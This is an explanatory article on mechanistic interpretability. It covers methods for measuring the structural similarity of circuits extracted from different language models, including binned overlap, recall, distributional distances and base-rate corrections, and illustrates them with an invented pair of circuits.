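# Measuring the structural similarity of circuits from different language models when their components do not correspond one to one

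## Why can circuits from two models not be matched component by component?

A circuit is the small part of a neural network that carries out one task, such as completing a repeated name or choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. The term comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the parts of a trained network to work out what algorithm it runs. Researchers have described circuits in many language models, most often in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. A further question is whether a circuit in one model is the same as a circuit in another. If it is, researchers can apply findings from a small, well-studied model to models that nobody has analyzed, rather than starting again with each one.

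Counting the parts that two circuits share works within a single model but usually fails between models, because the parts of different models have no common names. Measures of structural similarity instead compare how deep in the model each circuit's parts lie, what kinds of part it contains, how those parts connect and what each part does.

### The model as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, an output step converts each position's vector into a score for every possible next token.

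*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description of this machinery that most later work on circuits relies on. Its central element is the residual stream, which is the running sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Every head and every MLP block reads from the stream and adds its output to it. A head in layer 9 can therefore directly read what a head in layer 2 added, unless something in between has cancelled it.

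This gives a graph whose nodes are the components, meaning the attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge runs from one component to another whenever the output of the first is part of the input of the second. Since every component adds its output to the same stream, each has an edge to every component downstream of it, not only to those in the next layer. All the edges point forward, so the graph is a directed acyclic graph. GPT-2 small has twelve layers with twelve heads and one MLP block each, which makes 156 components, and *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges for its graph. That count treats each head's query, key and value as separate inputs. The query and key determine where the head attends, and the value determines what it passes on. A circuit is a subgraph that connects the embedding to the output and that researchers claim is responsible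 for a task.

### How researchers extract a circuit

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) described the common practice for finding circuits in three steps. First, researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicit it and a metric that measures it. Second, they decide how finely to divide the model, for instance into heads and MLP blocks or into single neurons. Third, they remove the parts that the behaviour does not depend on.

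Researchers remove edges by activation patching. For subject-verb agreement, for example, the clean prompt is "The keys on the cabinet", the corrupted prompt is "The key on the cabinet", and the metric is the probability of verbs that agree with the subject minus the probability of verbs that do not. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but replaces the activation passing along one edge with its value from the corrupted prompt. If the metric barely changes, the edge does not matter for agreement. Conmy and colleagues' ACDC algorithm works backwards from the output and deletes every edge whose corruption changes the model's predictions by less than a set threshold. On a task where GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges.

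Testing edges one at a time is slow, and it gets slower as models grow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of each edge instead. For an edge from *u* to *v*, it multiplies the difference between *u*'s corrupted and clean outputs by the gradient of the loss at *v*'s input. This scores every edge with two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate is wrong when the loss is flat at the clean prompt, because the gradient is then close to zero and even an important edge gets a score close to zero. To fix this, Hanna and colleagues introduced edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several points (five in their experiments) on the straight line between the corrupted and clean inputs. In the *MIB* benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), attribution methods of this kind and methods that learn a mask over the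 model's parts were the best at locating circuits.

Once every edge has a score, the researcher keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores and discards any node left without an incoming or an outgoing edge. The researcher then tests the circuit's faithfulness, which is how much of the model's behaviour on the task survives when everything outside the circuit is corrupted. Hanna and colleagues express this as (*m* − *b*′)/(*b* − *b*′), where *m* is the circuit's performance, *b* is the whole model's performance on clean prompts and *b*′ is its performance on corrupted ones. Faithfulness is 1 if the circuit does as well as the whole model and 0 if it does no better than the corrupted model. They looked for circuits with 1 to 2% of the edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

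Hanna and colleagues point out that many circuits may be equally faithful, that the researcher chooses the cut-off that sets the circuit's size, and that different extraction methods return different circuits for the same model and task. All of this adds noise to any comparison, in addition to the problem of matching component names across models.

### Labels without a common meaning

Researchers refer to a head by its layer and its number, as in "layer 5, head 3". The head number is arbitrary, because an attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows that reordering the heads' query, key, value and output matrices together leaves the layer's computation unchanged. The twelve heads in one layer of GPT-2 small can be ordered in 479,001,600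 ways, all of which give the same model. In some newer models, groups of heads share key and value matrices. *LEMON* (2026) notes that only reorderings that keep each group together preserve the computation in these models.

Layer numbers are only slightly better for matching components. Layers run in sequence, so swapping two of them changes the model's function. But *LEMON* also points out that a layer's number has no fixed meaning across models of different depth. Counting from 0, layer 11 is the last layer of a 12-layer model but close to the middle of a 24-layer one.

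Models also differ in how many components they have. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studies models ranging from 234 components in Gemma 2 2B to 1,188 in Qwen3 4B. A one-to-one matching between these two models would leave at least 954 of Qwen's components unmatched.

The last obstacle is that one model may use several heads to do what another does with one, even if their component counts agree. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact example. Suppose a head is replaced by two copies that attend to the same places, with the output of one scaled by α and the other by 1 − α. Together they add to the residual stream exactly what the original head added, so the function is the same but the graph has one more node. Training need not produce such a clean split, and the identity only holds for heads within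 one layer. Still, the example shows that two models can compute the same function even when no one-to-one pairing covers all their components.

### Three cases

How much of this trouble arises depends on how the two models are related.

A model and its fine-tuned version, such as Gemma 2 2B and its instruction-tuned variant, have identical sets of nodes. Fine-tuning starts from the trained weights and does not change the architecture, so layer 5, head 3 in the tuned model is an updated version of layer 5, head 3 in the original. The head's function may have changed, but comparing the two still makes sense. The components that two circuits share can therefore be counted directly. This overlap is usually expressed as intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of items in at least one of them. It ranges from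 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets.

The same measure works for two circuits inside one model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two circuits in GPT-2 Medium, one for naming the recipient in a sentence and one for naming an object's colour. The circuits shared 25 heads, four heads belonged only to the recipient circuit and three only to the colour circuit, which gives 25/32, or 0.78. (Merullo and colleagues add in a footnote that they have no exact solution to the problem of quantifying overlap, even here.)

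Two models with the same architecture but different random starting weights have graphs of the same shape, but components in the same position may do different work. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) therefore estimates which heads correspond from correlations between their activations. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured how close such correspondences are. They trained 50 copies each of small transformers with two, four and eight layers, and five copies each of 12-layer ones. For each head, they found the closest counterpart in the same layer of every other copy, using the cosine similarity of the two heads' attention patterns. In an 8-layer model, the average similarity fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. When they searched all layers, most heads' closest counterparts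 were still at a similar depth, though some around the middle were in neighbouring layers. Heads therefore correspond roughly between models trained from different starting weights, and least closely in the middle layers, but this is not a one-to-one matching because two heads may have the same closest counterpart.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a spectral method picked out the heads that matter for one task in six seeds of the same small 8-layer model. All four heads were in layer 0 in one seed, while every head was in layers 5 to 7 in the other five. Two of those five seeds share the labels "layer 6, head 2" and "layer 7, head 13", which gives a naive IoU of 2/8 even though head numbers don't correspond across seeds. The method probably explains part of the contrast between early and late layers. In one of the late-layer seeds, knocking out four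 heads in layer 0 cut the task score from 0.526 to 0.251, about as much as knocking out the heads the method had picked for that seed (0.273). Early heads evidently mattered there too, although the method didn't pick them. It is unclear whether those four in particular mattered, because the control heads came from layers 6 and 7 rather than layer 0.

Models with different architectures differ in their component counts and layer numbers, and researchers have mostly compared their circuits in words. Merullo and colleagues did this when they looked in GPT-2 Medium for the recipient-naming circuit that earlier work had found in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence in which Matthew and Robert have fun together and Robert then gives a ring to someone, the model should answer "Matthew". They found every kind of component from the smaller model in the larger one, but the heads that lower the score of whatever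 they attend to behaved differently. These heads attend to all the names in GPT-2 small, while in GPT-2 Medium a single head attends only to the repeated name and is the most important head in the circuit. The comparison is informative, but it relies on descriptions and gives no numerical measure of similarity.

### What "the same circuit" could mean

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five kinds of correspondence that do not require two circuits to share components. Trott models them on neurophysiology, where researchers classify cells across animals by gene expression, function, timing and connections, although no two brains are alike. Two circuits correspond functionally if their components meet the same definition of what they do, wherever they are in the model. They correspond positionally if their components lie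 in the same layer or at the same fraction of the model's depth. They correspond relationally if their components connect to others in the same way; for example, heads of one kind might always come right after heads of another kind. They correspond developmentally if their components emerge at the same point in training, and configurationally if their components occupy the same region of weight or activation space.

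Trott thinks function is probably the only one of the five that is necessary for calling two circuits implementations of the same thing. He treats the other four as additional grounds, which strengthen the claim when they agree and are informative when they don't.

Trott tested two of the five, timing and position, on a deliberately easy case: previous-token heads, which attend from each token to the one just before it. These heads are simple and useful to any language model, so if nothing about them carried over between near-identical models, anything more complicated would be unlikely to carry over either. He used the Pythia models, a research suite that includes intermediate checkpoints, in four sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters with nine seeds each. At 16 checkpoints per model, he fed in English stories and computed the average share of attention that each head gives from a token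 to its predecessor.

Strong previous-token attention emerged at about the same point in training in all four model sizes, around 1,000 steps or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 training runs accounted for 95% of the variance. Trajectories correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between models of different sizes, though larger models developed this attention somewhat earlier and reached higher peaks. The heads' position was much less regular than their timing. In the 14-million-parameter model, they tended to appear in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and across sizes there was only some sign of a peak in the middle layers.

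The contrast between timing and position is real but somewhat uneven, because Trott's timing curves follow the highest value that any head in the model reaches, which requires no matching, whereas position depends on which head it is. His result does not conflict with that of Bali and colleagues, who still count a counterpart one layer away as being at a similar depth. The main limitation, which Trott acknowledges, is that he identified these heads by where they attend and did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions. Timing also cannot be compared for most pairs of models, because developers seldom release the training checkpoints. Someone with two finished models and two extracted circuits can still compare position, relations and, with further tests, function.

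### An invented pair

Two small made-up circuits show the problem in numbers. Circuit A comes from a model with 12 layers and circuit B from a model with 24, counting layers from 0 in both. The attention heads in them have three roles:

- A previous-token head attends to the token immediately before the current one and records what it was.
- An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it, so that after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" it favours "ley".
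- A mover head attends to a token earlier in the prompt and raises that token's score as the next word.

| | Circuit A (12 layers) | Circuit B (24 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | layer 2 | layers 4 and 5 |
| Induction heads | layer 5 | layer 11 |
| Mover heads | layer 9 | layers 15 and 19 |
| MLP blocks | layer 10 | layer 21 |

With E for the embedding, O for the output and a bare number for the head in that layer, the edges are:

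- Circuit A: E→2, 2→5, 5→9, 9→O, 9→MLP10, MLP10→O.
- Circuit B: E→4, E→5, 4→11, 5→11, 11→15, 11→19, 15→O, 19→O, 19→MLP21, MLP21→O.

Most people would say circuits A and B have the same design, except that in two places B uses two heads where A uses one. In both, previous-token heads feed an induction head, the induction head feeds movers, and the last mover reaches the output both directly and through an MLP block.

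Head numbers are arbitrary, so a naive comparison labels each component only by its type and layer. Circuit A becomes the set {head 2, head 5, head 9, MLP 10} and circuit B the set {head 4, head 5, head 11, head 15, head 19, MLP 21}. They share one label, "head 5", out of nine different labels, so the node IoU is 1/9, or 0.11. This count leaves out E and O because every circuit contains them; including them would raise the IoU to 3/11 without any change in the circuits. The two circuits have 16 different edges in all and share none of them. By comparison, Hanna and colleagues found a node IoU of at least 0.25 between the circuits for any two of the tasks they compared inside GPT-2 small, including unrelated tasks.

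The one match is also wrong, because the layer 5 head is the induction head in circuit A but a previous-token head in circuit B. The entire score of 1/9 therefore comes from pairing two components that do different jobs. Matching by hand would fix that error but would not bring the score to 1. Circuit A has four components and circuit B has six, so even a perfect one-to-one pairing leaves two of B's heads unmatched, and the IoU can be at most 4/6.

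## How is overlap measured once layers are put on a common scale?

Circuits A and B scored only 1/9 because "head 5" refers to different places in a 12-layer and a 24-layer model. The simplest fix is to replace layer numbers with coarse labels that components in different models can share, such as "attention head in the second quarter of the layers", and compute IoU on those labels.

### From layer numbers to shared labels

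The calculation has five steps:

1. Divide each component's layer number by the number of layers in its model. This gives its relative depth, which runs from 0 to just under 1 if layers count from 0.
2. Cut the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width. With four bins, the first holds depths below 0.25, the second holds depths from 0.25 to just under 0.5, and so on.
3. Label each node by its type and bin. H2 is then any attention head in the second quarter of the layers, and M4 is any MLP block in the last quarter.
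4. Label each edge by the labels of its two ends, such as H1→H2. The embedding E and the output O keep their names, since every model has them.
5. Compute the IoU of the two circuits' labels, separately for nodes and edges.

The last step has two versions. The set version considers only whether a label occurs in a circuit, so ten heads in the second quarter count the same as one. The multiset version also counts how often each label occurs. If label *x* occurs *a*ₓ times in one circuit and *b*ₓ times in the other, the score is Σ min(*a*ₓ, *b*ₓ) / Σ max(*a*ₓ, *b*ₓ), where both sums run over all labels.

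With four bins, the invented pair gets these labels:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2/12 = 0.17 (H1) | 4/24 = 0.17 (H1), 5/24 = 0.21 (H1) |
| Induction heads | 5/12 = 0.42 (H2) | 11/24 = 0.46 (H2) |
| Mover heads | 9/12 = 0.75 (H4) | 15/24 = 0.63 (H3), 19/24 = 0.79 (H4) |
| MLP blocks | 10/12 = 0.83 (M4) | 21/24 = 0.88 (M4) |

Without E and O, circuit A has the node labels H1, H2, H4 and M4, and circuit B has the same four plus H3, so the set IoU is 4/5. The multiset version also counts B's second H1, which lowers the score to 4/6, the highest any one-to-one pairing of their nodes can reach.

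All six of A's edge labels occur in B. B has two more, H2→H3 and H3→O, so the set IoU for edges is 6/8. B also has E→H1 and H1→H2 twice each, which brings it to ten edges and makes the multiset IoU 6/10. Under the naive comparison, A and B shared no edges.

The set version is nearly useless for circuits of realistic size. Four bins and two component types give eight node labels, which together with E and O allow 57 edge labels. The circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) have between 400 and 3,600 edges. Two circuits that large could each contain most of the 57 labels and so get a high score even if their designs differ.

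The multiset version avoids this problem but is sensitive to duplication. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that larger Pythia models need more heads of the same kind for the same task. On the recipient-naming task, the 70-million-parameter model's circuit had the fewest nodes and the 2.8-billion-parameter model's had the most. A multiset score between these two would fall well below 1 even if the larger circuit were the smaller one with every head doubled. That score is too low if doubled heads count as the same design, and there is no neutral way to decide whether they do.

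### Heads near a bin boundary

If circuit A's mover head were in layer 8 instead of layer 9, its relative depth would fall from 0.75 to 0.67 and its label would change from H4 to H3. Two of its three edges, H2→H3 and H3→O, would still have counterparts in circuit B, but the third, H3→M4, would not. B's H2→H4, H4→O and H4→M4 would no longer have counterparts in A.

| | Set, layer 9 | Set, layer 8 | Multiset, layer 9 | Multiset, layer 8 |
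|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 4/5 | 4/5 | 4/6 | 4/6 |
| Edges | 6/8 | 5/9 | 6/10 | 5/11 |

The set score for edges drops from 0.75 to 0.56 because one head moved by one layer. The node scores stay the same, but only because B happens to have a mover in each of the last two quarters. Edge scores are generally more fragile than node scores, since an edge's label changes if either end crosses a boundary.

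Seemingly minor choices, such as how layers are numbered and how many bins are used, have effects of the same size. If layers are numbered from 1 instead of 0 and the bins stay the same, four of the ten components in the pair land exactly on a boundary and move into the next bin, which lowers the set score for edges from 0.75 to 0.60. With two bins, both set scores are 1, but with 24 bins the node score is back at 1/9, because a 12-layer model can only occupy every other bin. The one match is correct this time, as it pairs two previous-token heads. It makes little sense to use more bins than the shallower model has layers.

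There are several ways to soften the boundaries between bins. One is to repeat the calculation with shifted boundaries and different numbers of bins, and report the range of scores. Another is to let bins overlap, so that a head at depth 0.74 counts towards both the third and the fourth quarter. A third is to drop bins and give partial credit for nearby depths. For example, two heads could get a credit of 1 at equal depth, falling steadily to 0 when they are a quarter of the model apart, and an edge could get the product of the credits at its two ends. After pairing the edges of the two circuits to maximize the total credit *c*, the score is *c* divided by the total number of edges in both circuits minus *c*. When the mover in the invented pair shifts from layer 9 to layer 8, this score falls from 0.44 to 0.40, while the multiset score falls from 0.60 to 0.45. Partial credit is steadier,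 but it requires choosing how fast the credit falls, and it lowers the score of A and B for offsets of a twenty-fourth of the model, which are too small to be meaningful.

Neither overlapping bins nor partial credit seems to have been used on circuits, but plain bins have been used to line up results from different models. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel et al., 2026) studied five models that grade text. Within each model, it compared the circuit for rating how similar two sentences are with the circuits for other grading tasks, calculating the IoU of exact edges layer by layer. It then sorted the layers into ten bins of relative depth, so that results from models of different depths could be set side by side. In all five models, the overlap between rating tasks rose above a random baseline by the middle layers and stayed there to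 the end. The study did not compare circuits from different models with each other. Computing IoU between models on binned labels is an obvious next step, but it seems to be untested.

### Circuits of different size

Even with perfect labels, IoU is low when one circuit is much larger than the other. For two circuits of given sizes, IoU is highest when the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. Their intersection is then the smaller circuit and their union is the larger one, so IoU equals the smaller circuit's size divided by the larger's.

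Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, ran into this limit when they compared two circuits that detect errors in a worked addition problem, one for a wrong sum and one for a wrong number in the final answer. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the circuits had 245 and 53 edges and shared 49. Their IoU is 49/249, or 0.20, close to the maximum of 53/245, or 0.22, for circuits of these sizes. The low IoU therefore mostly reflects the difference in size, not a lack of shared edges.

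Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore also reported intersection over minimum, which divides the number of shared items by the size of the smaller circuit. Here it is 49/53, or 0.92. Across the four models they studied, IoU varied from 0.20 to 0.80, while intersection over minimum stayed between 0.75 and 0.92. They attributed most of the variation in IoU to differences in circuit size.

Recall is a related, directional measure. The recall of circuit 2 by circuit 1 is the share of circuit 2's items that circuit 1 contains. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* adds such a measure because IoU does not show whether one circuit contains the other. In that work, circuits for low-frequency inputs contained most of the edges in the circuits for high-frequency inputs. For the invented pair, B's recall of A's edge labels is 6/6, while A's recall of B's is 6/8 as sets and 6/10 as multisets. Intersection over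 minimum is 1. These numbers describe the pair rather well, since everything in A has a counterpart in B and B has something extra.

With both measures, a large circuit can score well merely because of its size. A model's complete graph, for example, has perfect recall of every circuit in the model because it contains them all. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) found that this is a problem in practice when they tested an idea from neuroscience in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* Some neuroscientists hold that the human brain handles the form of language, such as grammar, in different regions from the reasoning and knowledge that people express through it. If language models were organized in the same way, circuits for formal tasks should overlap strongly with one another and only weakly with circuits for functional tasks.

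They chose five formal tasks, including subject-verb agreement and forming the plural of invented words, and five functional ones, including naming a country's capital and tracking which object is in which box. They ran the tasks on five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task and model, they ranked the edges by EAP-IG score and took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. Because they set a threshold for faithfulness rather than size, the circuits varied in size. On average, the circuit for subject-verb agreement contained 0.71% of a model's edges, and the one for recalling the colour of an object contained 3.00%. The IoU of two circuits of those sizes cannot exceed about 0.24.

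The median IoU between two tasks was 0.11. It was 0.15 for two formal tasks and 0.11 for two functional tasks or one of each, so there was hardly any sign of a shared formal network. Only a few groups of closely related tasks overlapped noticeably more. IoU was 0.43 between naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, and it averaged 0.27 among three tasks about tracking who or what is where.

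A difference in size between two circuits limits their IoU, so a low value could hide small formal circuits inside large functional ones. Hanna and colleagues therefore also measured recall, which avoids this limit but is biased towards large circuits. Recall depended mostly on size. Large circuits of either category contained much of the others, and small circuits contained little. Some functional circuits were small and some formal ones were large, and the functional circuits as a group did not contain the formal ones.

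Their third measure was how well one task's circuit performed on another task. It separated formal tasks from functional ones, which overlap had not done. The difference was modest, with medians of 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 between tasks of different types.

These comparisons were each made within a single model, then averaged over the five models. Coarse labels make the size problem worse, because a large circuit may have a component of each type in every bin and so contain every possible node label. It seems best to report IoU, both recalls and both circuit sizes together, since the scores are hard to interpret without the sizes.

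### Is equal relative depth a fair match?

Binning assumes that a component 40% of the way through one model is comparable to one at the same relative depth in another. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) provides the best general support for this assumption. Wolfram and Schein ran 2,048 web texts through 24 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each text and layer, they listed the ten other texts with the most similar activations, then compared the lists across models. In every pair of models, the lists agreed more for layers at corresponding depths than for other layers. A layer's closest match in another model was never far from the same relative depth.

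However, their statistical test defines "corresponding" loosely. For a 32-layer and an 80-layer model, it counts layer 16 of the first as corresponding to any layer from 16 to 64 of the second, a range from 20% to 80% of the way through. They also found that matching layers are not evenly spaced across models. Between Mistral-7B (32 layers) and Llama-3.1-70B (80 layers), the early layers match almost one to one, while the larger model's middle layers match fewer layers in the smaller. Layer 10 is at a relative depth of 0.31 in Mistral and 0.13 in Llama, so four bins would give different labels to two layers with similar activations. For models of very different depth, it would be safer to work out which layers correspond first and base the bins on that.

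Similar activations do not guarantee similar heads, either. In their head-stability study, Bali and colleagues compared retrained copies of the same architecture, where relative depth should work best because the copies have the same number of layers. The residual stream, which Wolfram and Schein measured, was consistently more stable between copies than the attention heads were. In models with 8 and 12 layers, the least stable layer was at a relative depth of roughly 0.4 to 0.8, the same middle region where some heads had their closest counterpart one layer away.

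This is awkward for binning because two of the three boundaries between quarters, at 0.5 and 0.75, fall inside the unstable region. In an 8-layer model each quarter has only two layers, so a head that shifts by one layer has about an even chance of changing its label. Trott's previous-token heads also changed layers from seed to seed. Some of the binned difference between two circuits is therefore probably ordinary variation between training runs, and the amount depends on factors that have little to do with the circuit. Bali and colleagues found that longer prompts made heads less stable, and that training with the optimizer AdamW instead of Adam made them more stable in the deeper models.

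They did find some support for relative depth across architectures. When they mapped heads from all their models together by activation, heads at similar relative depths lay close together. They conclude that a head's relative depth determines its role more than the model's number of layers does. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a map, and their models had at most 12 layers.

The assumption can fail even within one model family. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) lists the five heads that contribute most to the recipient-naming task in each of six models. All five are in layer 0 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, but in layer 23, the last layer, in Qwen2.5-0.5B. With four bins, the set IoU between the smallest model and either of the others is 0. The ablation method is part of the reason. Groups of heads in these models share keys and values, and disabling the shared part disables the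 whole group, so five top heads in one layer may be a single finding counted five times.

The Pythia models on the same list show the opposite problem. The top five heads of Pythia-160M are in layers 1, 3, 7, 8 and 11 of 12, and those of Pythia-1.4B are in layers 0, 10, 12, 15 and 23 of 24. Both models have two of these heads in the third quarter of the layers and one in each of the other quarters, so even the multiset IoU is 1. But five heads spread across a model will often fall into four bins similarly by chance, and the list doesn't show that the heads in one quarter do the same job in both models. For Pythia-6.9B, whose top heads are all in the second half, the multiset IoU with Pythia-160M is 3/7.

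### Position without function

Binned overlap measures where a circuit's parts are in the model and which regions they connect. It can distinguish a circuit that works mostly in early layers from one that works mostly in late layers, or a circuit that routes its output through late MLP blocks from one that does not.

These scores don't measure what the parts do. If the head in layer 5 of circuit A copied punctuation instead of contributing to induction, every score above would be the same. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that models with about a billion parameters differ in which heads the recipient-naming task depends on and in the types of attention pattern those heads have. Two such circuits could occupy the same bins and still work differently.

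Bins also hide which of several heads in the same bin is connected. Suppose that in circuit B the embedding fed only the previous-token head in layer 4, and only the one in layer 5 fed the induction head. No path would lead from the embedding to the output. The labels E→H1 and H1→H2 would still occur, so the set IoU with circuit A would stay at 6/8, and the multiset IoU would rise from 6/10 to 6/8 because the duplicates would be gone. The usual clean-up after extraction would catch this break, but not a circuit whose paths run through different heads in the same quarter.

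*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) provides a real example of matching depth with different wiring. It studies how a number in the prompt pulls a model's numerical estimate towards it. Within each model, the effects of low and high numbers were concentrated at nearly identical depths, but the top 5% of edges for the two effects overlapped only partly.

MLP blocks cause a further loss of detail. Hanna and colleagues found every MLP block in every task's circuit, and the edges common to all tasks ran mostly between MLP blocks, across the model's full depth. With four bins, any two such circuits share the labels M1, M2, M3 and M4. There are at most four other node labels, so the node set IoU is at least 4/8 for any pair of tasks. Overlap between whole components can be uninformative even without bins. Li and Subramani found that component-level circuits in the Gemma 2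 models overlapped by 0.62 to 1.00 for any two tasks, and the circuits for Boolean logic and for recipient naming were identical.

One response is to leave out the MLP blocks that all tasks share, though this may change the overlap less than expected. When Hanna and colleagues removed everything common to all ten tasks, the circuits shrank by half or more, but the median IoU fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. Those values are for exact edges. The effect could well be larger on binned labels, because the shared MLP blocks make up half of the available node labels.

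## What do distributions by layer and component type show?

Binned overlap still involves looking for a counterpart to each component or edge. A looser method is to compare only the proportions of each kind of component or edge, such as the share of edges that run from one attention head to another. These shares always add up to 1, so a circuit of 50 components and one of 500 can have the same profile. The difference in size, which limits IoU, therefore has no direct effect on this comparison.

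### Summaries and distances

The main summaries are:

- The share of nodes by type, meaning attention heads or MLP blocks.
- The share of edges by type pair, such as head to head or head to MLP.
- The cumulative share by relative depth. For each depth *x*, *F*(*x*) is the share of the circuit's components at depth *x* or below. A circuit spread evenly over the layers gives a straight diagonal line.
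- The mean depth of attribution, Σ *l*·*A*ₗ / Σ *A*ₗ, where *A*ₗ is the total attribution score of the components in layer *l*.

Total variation is a simple distance between two distributions *p* and *q* over the same categories. It equals ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|, which is the share of one circuit's items that would have to change category to give it the other's distribution. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no category in common. For the edges of the invented pair, the shares are:

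| Edge type | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding to head | 1/6 = 0.17 | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| Head to head | 2/6 = 0.33 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| Head to output | 1/6 = 0.17 | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| Head to MLP | 1/6 = 0.17 | 1/10 = 0.10 |
| MLP to output | 1/6 = 0.17 | 1/10 = 0.10 |

The total variation is 0.13. The circuits are this close because B's extra heads bring extra edges of types that A already has.

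Now suppose that B's edge 4→15 replaced 4→11, so that the previous-token head in layer 4 fed a mover head and bypassed the induction head. This is a real change of design, since nothing in A sends previous-token information straight to a mover. But both edges run from head to head, so the total variation is still 0.13. The node summaries stay the same too, because the components haven't changed. None of these summaries registers which component feeds which. (The binned set IoU for edges would fall from 6/8 to 6/9.)

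Total variation works well for component types, which have no natural order, but poorly for depth. The total variation between A and B is 0.83 when exact relative depths are compared, because 4/24 is the only depth at which both have a component. A head one layer off counts as much as one at the opposite end of the model. Grouping the components by quarter of the model's depth lowers the distance to 0.25 but brings back the problem of bin boundaries. If A's mover head shifts from layer 9 to layer 8, the distance drops to 0.17.

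The earth mover's distance accounts for how far apart the components are. It treats each distribution as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. Along a single dimension such as depth, this is the area between the two cumulative curves, ∫ |*F*_A(*x*) − *F*_B(*x*)| d*x*. For the invented pair it is 0.063, or 1.5 layers of a 24-layer model. Shifting A's mover head by one layer changes it only to 0.056. In general, moving a component that makes up a share *s* of the circuit by a distance *d* changes the result by at most *s* times *d*.

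Mean depth is a cruder basis for comparison than the earth mover's distance. If every component counts equally, A's mean depth is 0.54 and B's is 0.52. The difference between two means can never exceed the earth mover's distance, but it can be much smaller. For example, a circuit entirely in the middle of a model has the same mean depth as one split evenly between the first and last layers, although the earth mover's distance between them is about 0.5.

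### Correcting for what the model contains

Li and Subramani reported type and depth profiles for five models: Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction-tuned version of each, and Qwen3-4B. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, recipient naming, a multiple-choice question about an object's colour, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They extracted circuits with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which multiplies the same activation difference by a modified gradient. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of components. A task's circuit consists of the components selected for at least half of its prompts.

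Under EAP-IG, MLP blocks made up 93.5% of the average circuit in Gemma 2 2B, 98.5% in its instruction-tuned version, and about 34% in Llama-3.2-3B. The total variation distance between Gemma 2 2B and Llama is therefore 0.59. This might seem to show that Gemma does these tasks almost entirely with MLP blocks while Llama relies mostly on attention heads.

Much of this gap arises because the models have different numbers of attention heads per MLP block. Each layer has one MLP block, but the number of heads per layer is 8 in Gemma 2 2B, 24 in Llama-3.2-3B and 32 in Qwen3-4B. The top 10% of components is 24 components in Gemma, so its 26 MLP blocks can fill the whole selection. In Llama it is 70 components, so the model's 28 MLP blocks can make up at most 40% of the selection for one prompt. On addition, Llama reached that limit. The three models look much alike in the share of their MLP blocks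 selected on this task, with the average selection including all 28 in Llama, 23.7 of 26 in Gemma and 35.1 of 36 in Qwen.

The standard correction is to divide each type's share of the circuit by its share of the whole model, which is its base rate. A ratio of 1 means that the type is as common in the circuit as in the model. Averaging Li and Subramani's EAP-IG results over the six tasks gives:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
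|---|---|---|---|
| MLP share of the model | 11.1% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| MLP share of the circuit, top 10% | 93.5% | 34% | 33% |
| Ratio to base rate | 8.4 | 8.6 | 11.0 |
| MLP share of the circuit, top 20% | 60% | 19% | 17% |
| Ratio to base rate | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.5 |

After the correction, Gemma no longer stands out. However, the ratios mostly reflect the size of the circuits and the fact that they contain nearly all MLP blocks. If a circuit contains every MLP block and makes up a fraction *k* of the model, the ratio is 1/*k* whatever the model's shape, so it would be 10 for a tenth of the model and 5 for a fifth. The values in the table are close to 1/*k*. It therefore helps to also report how many of the model's heads and how many of its MLP blocks the circuit contains.

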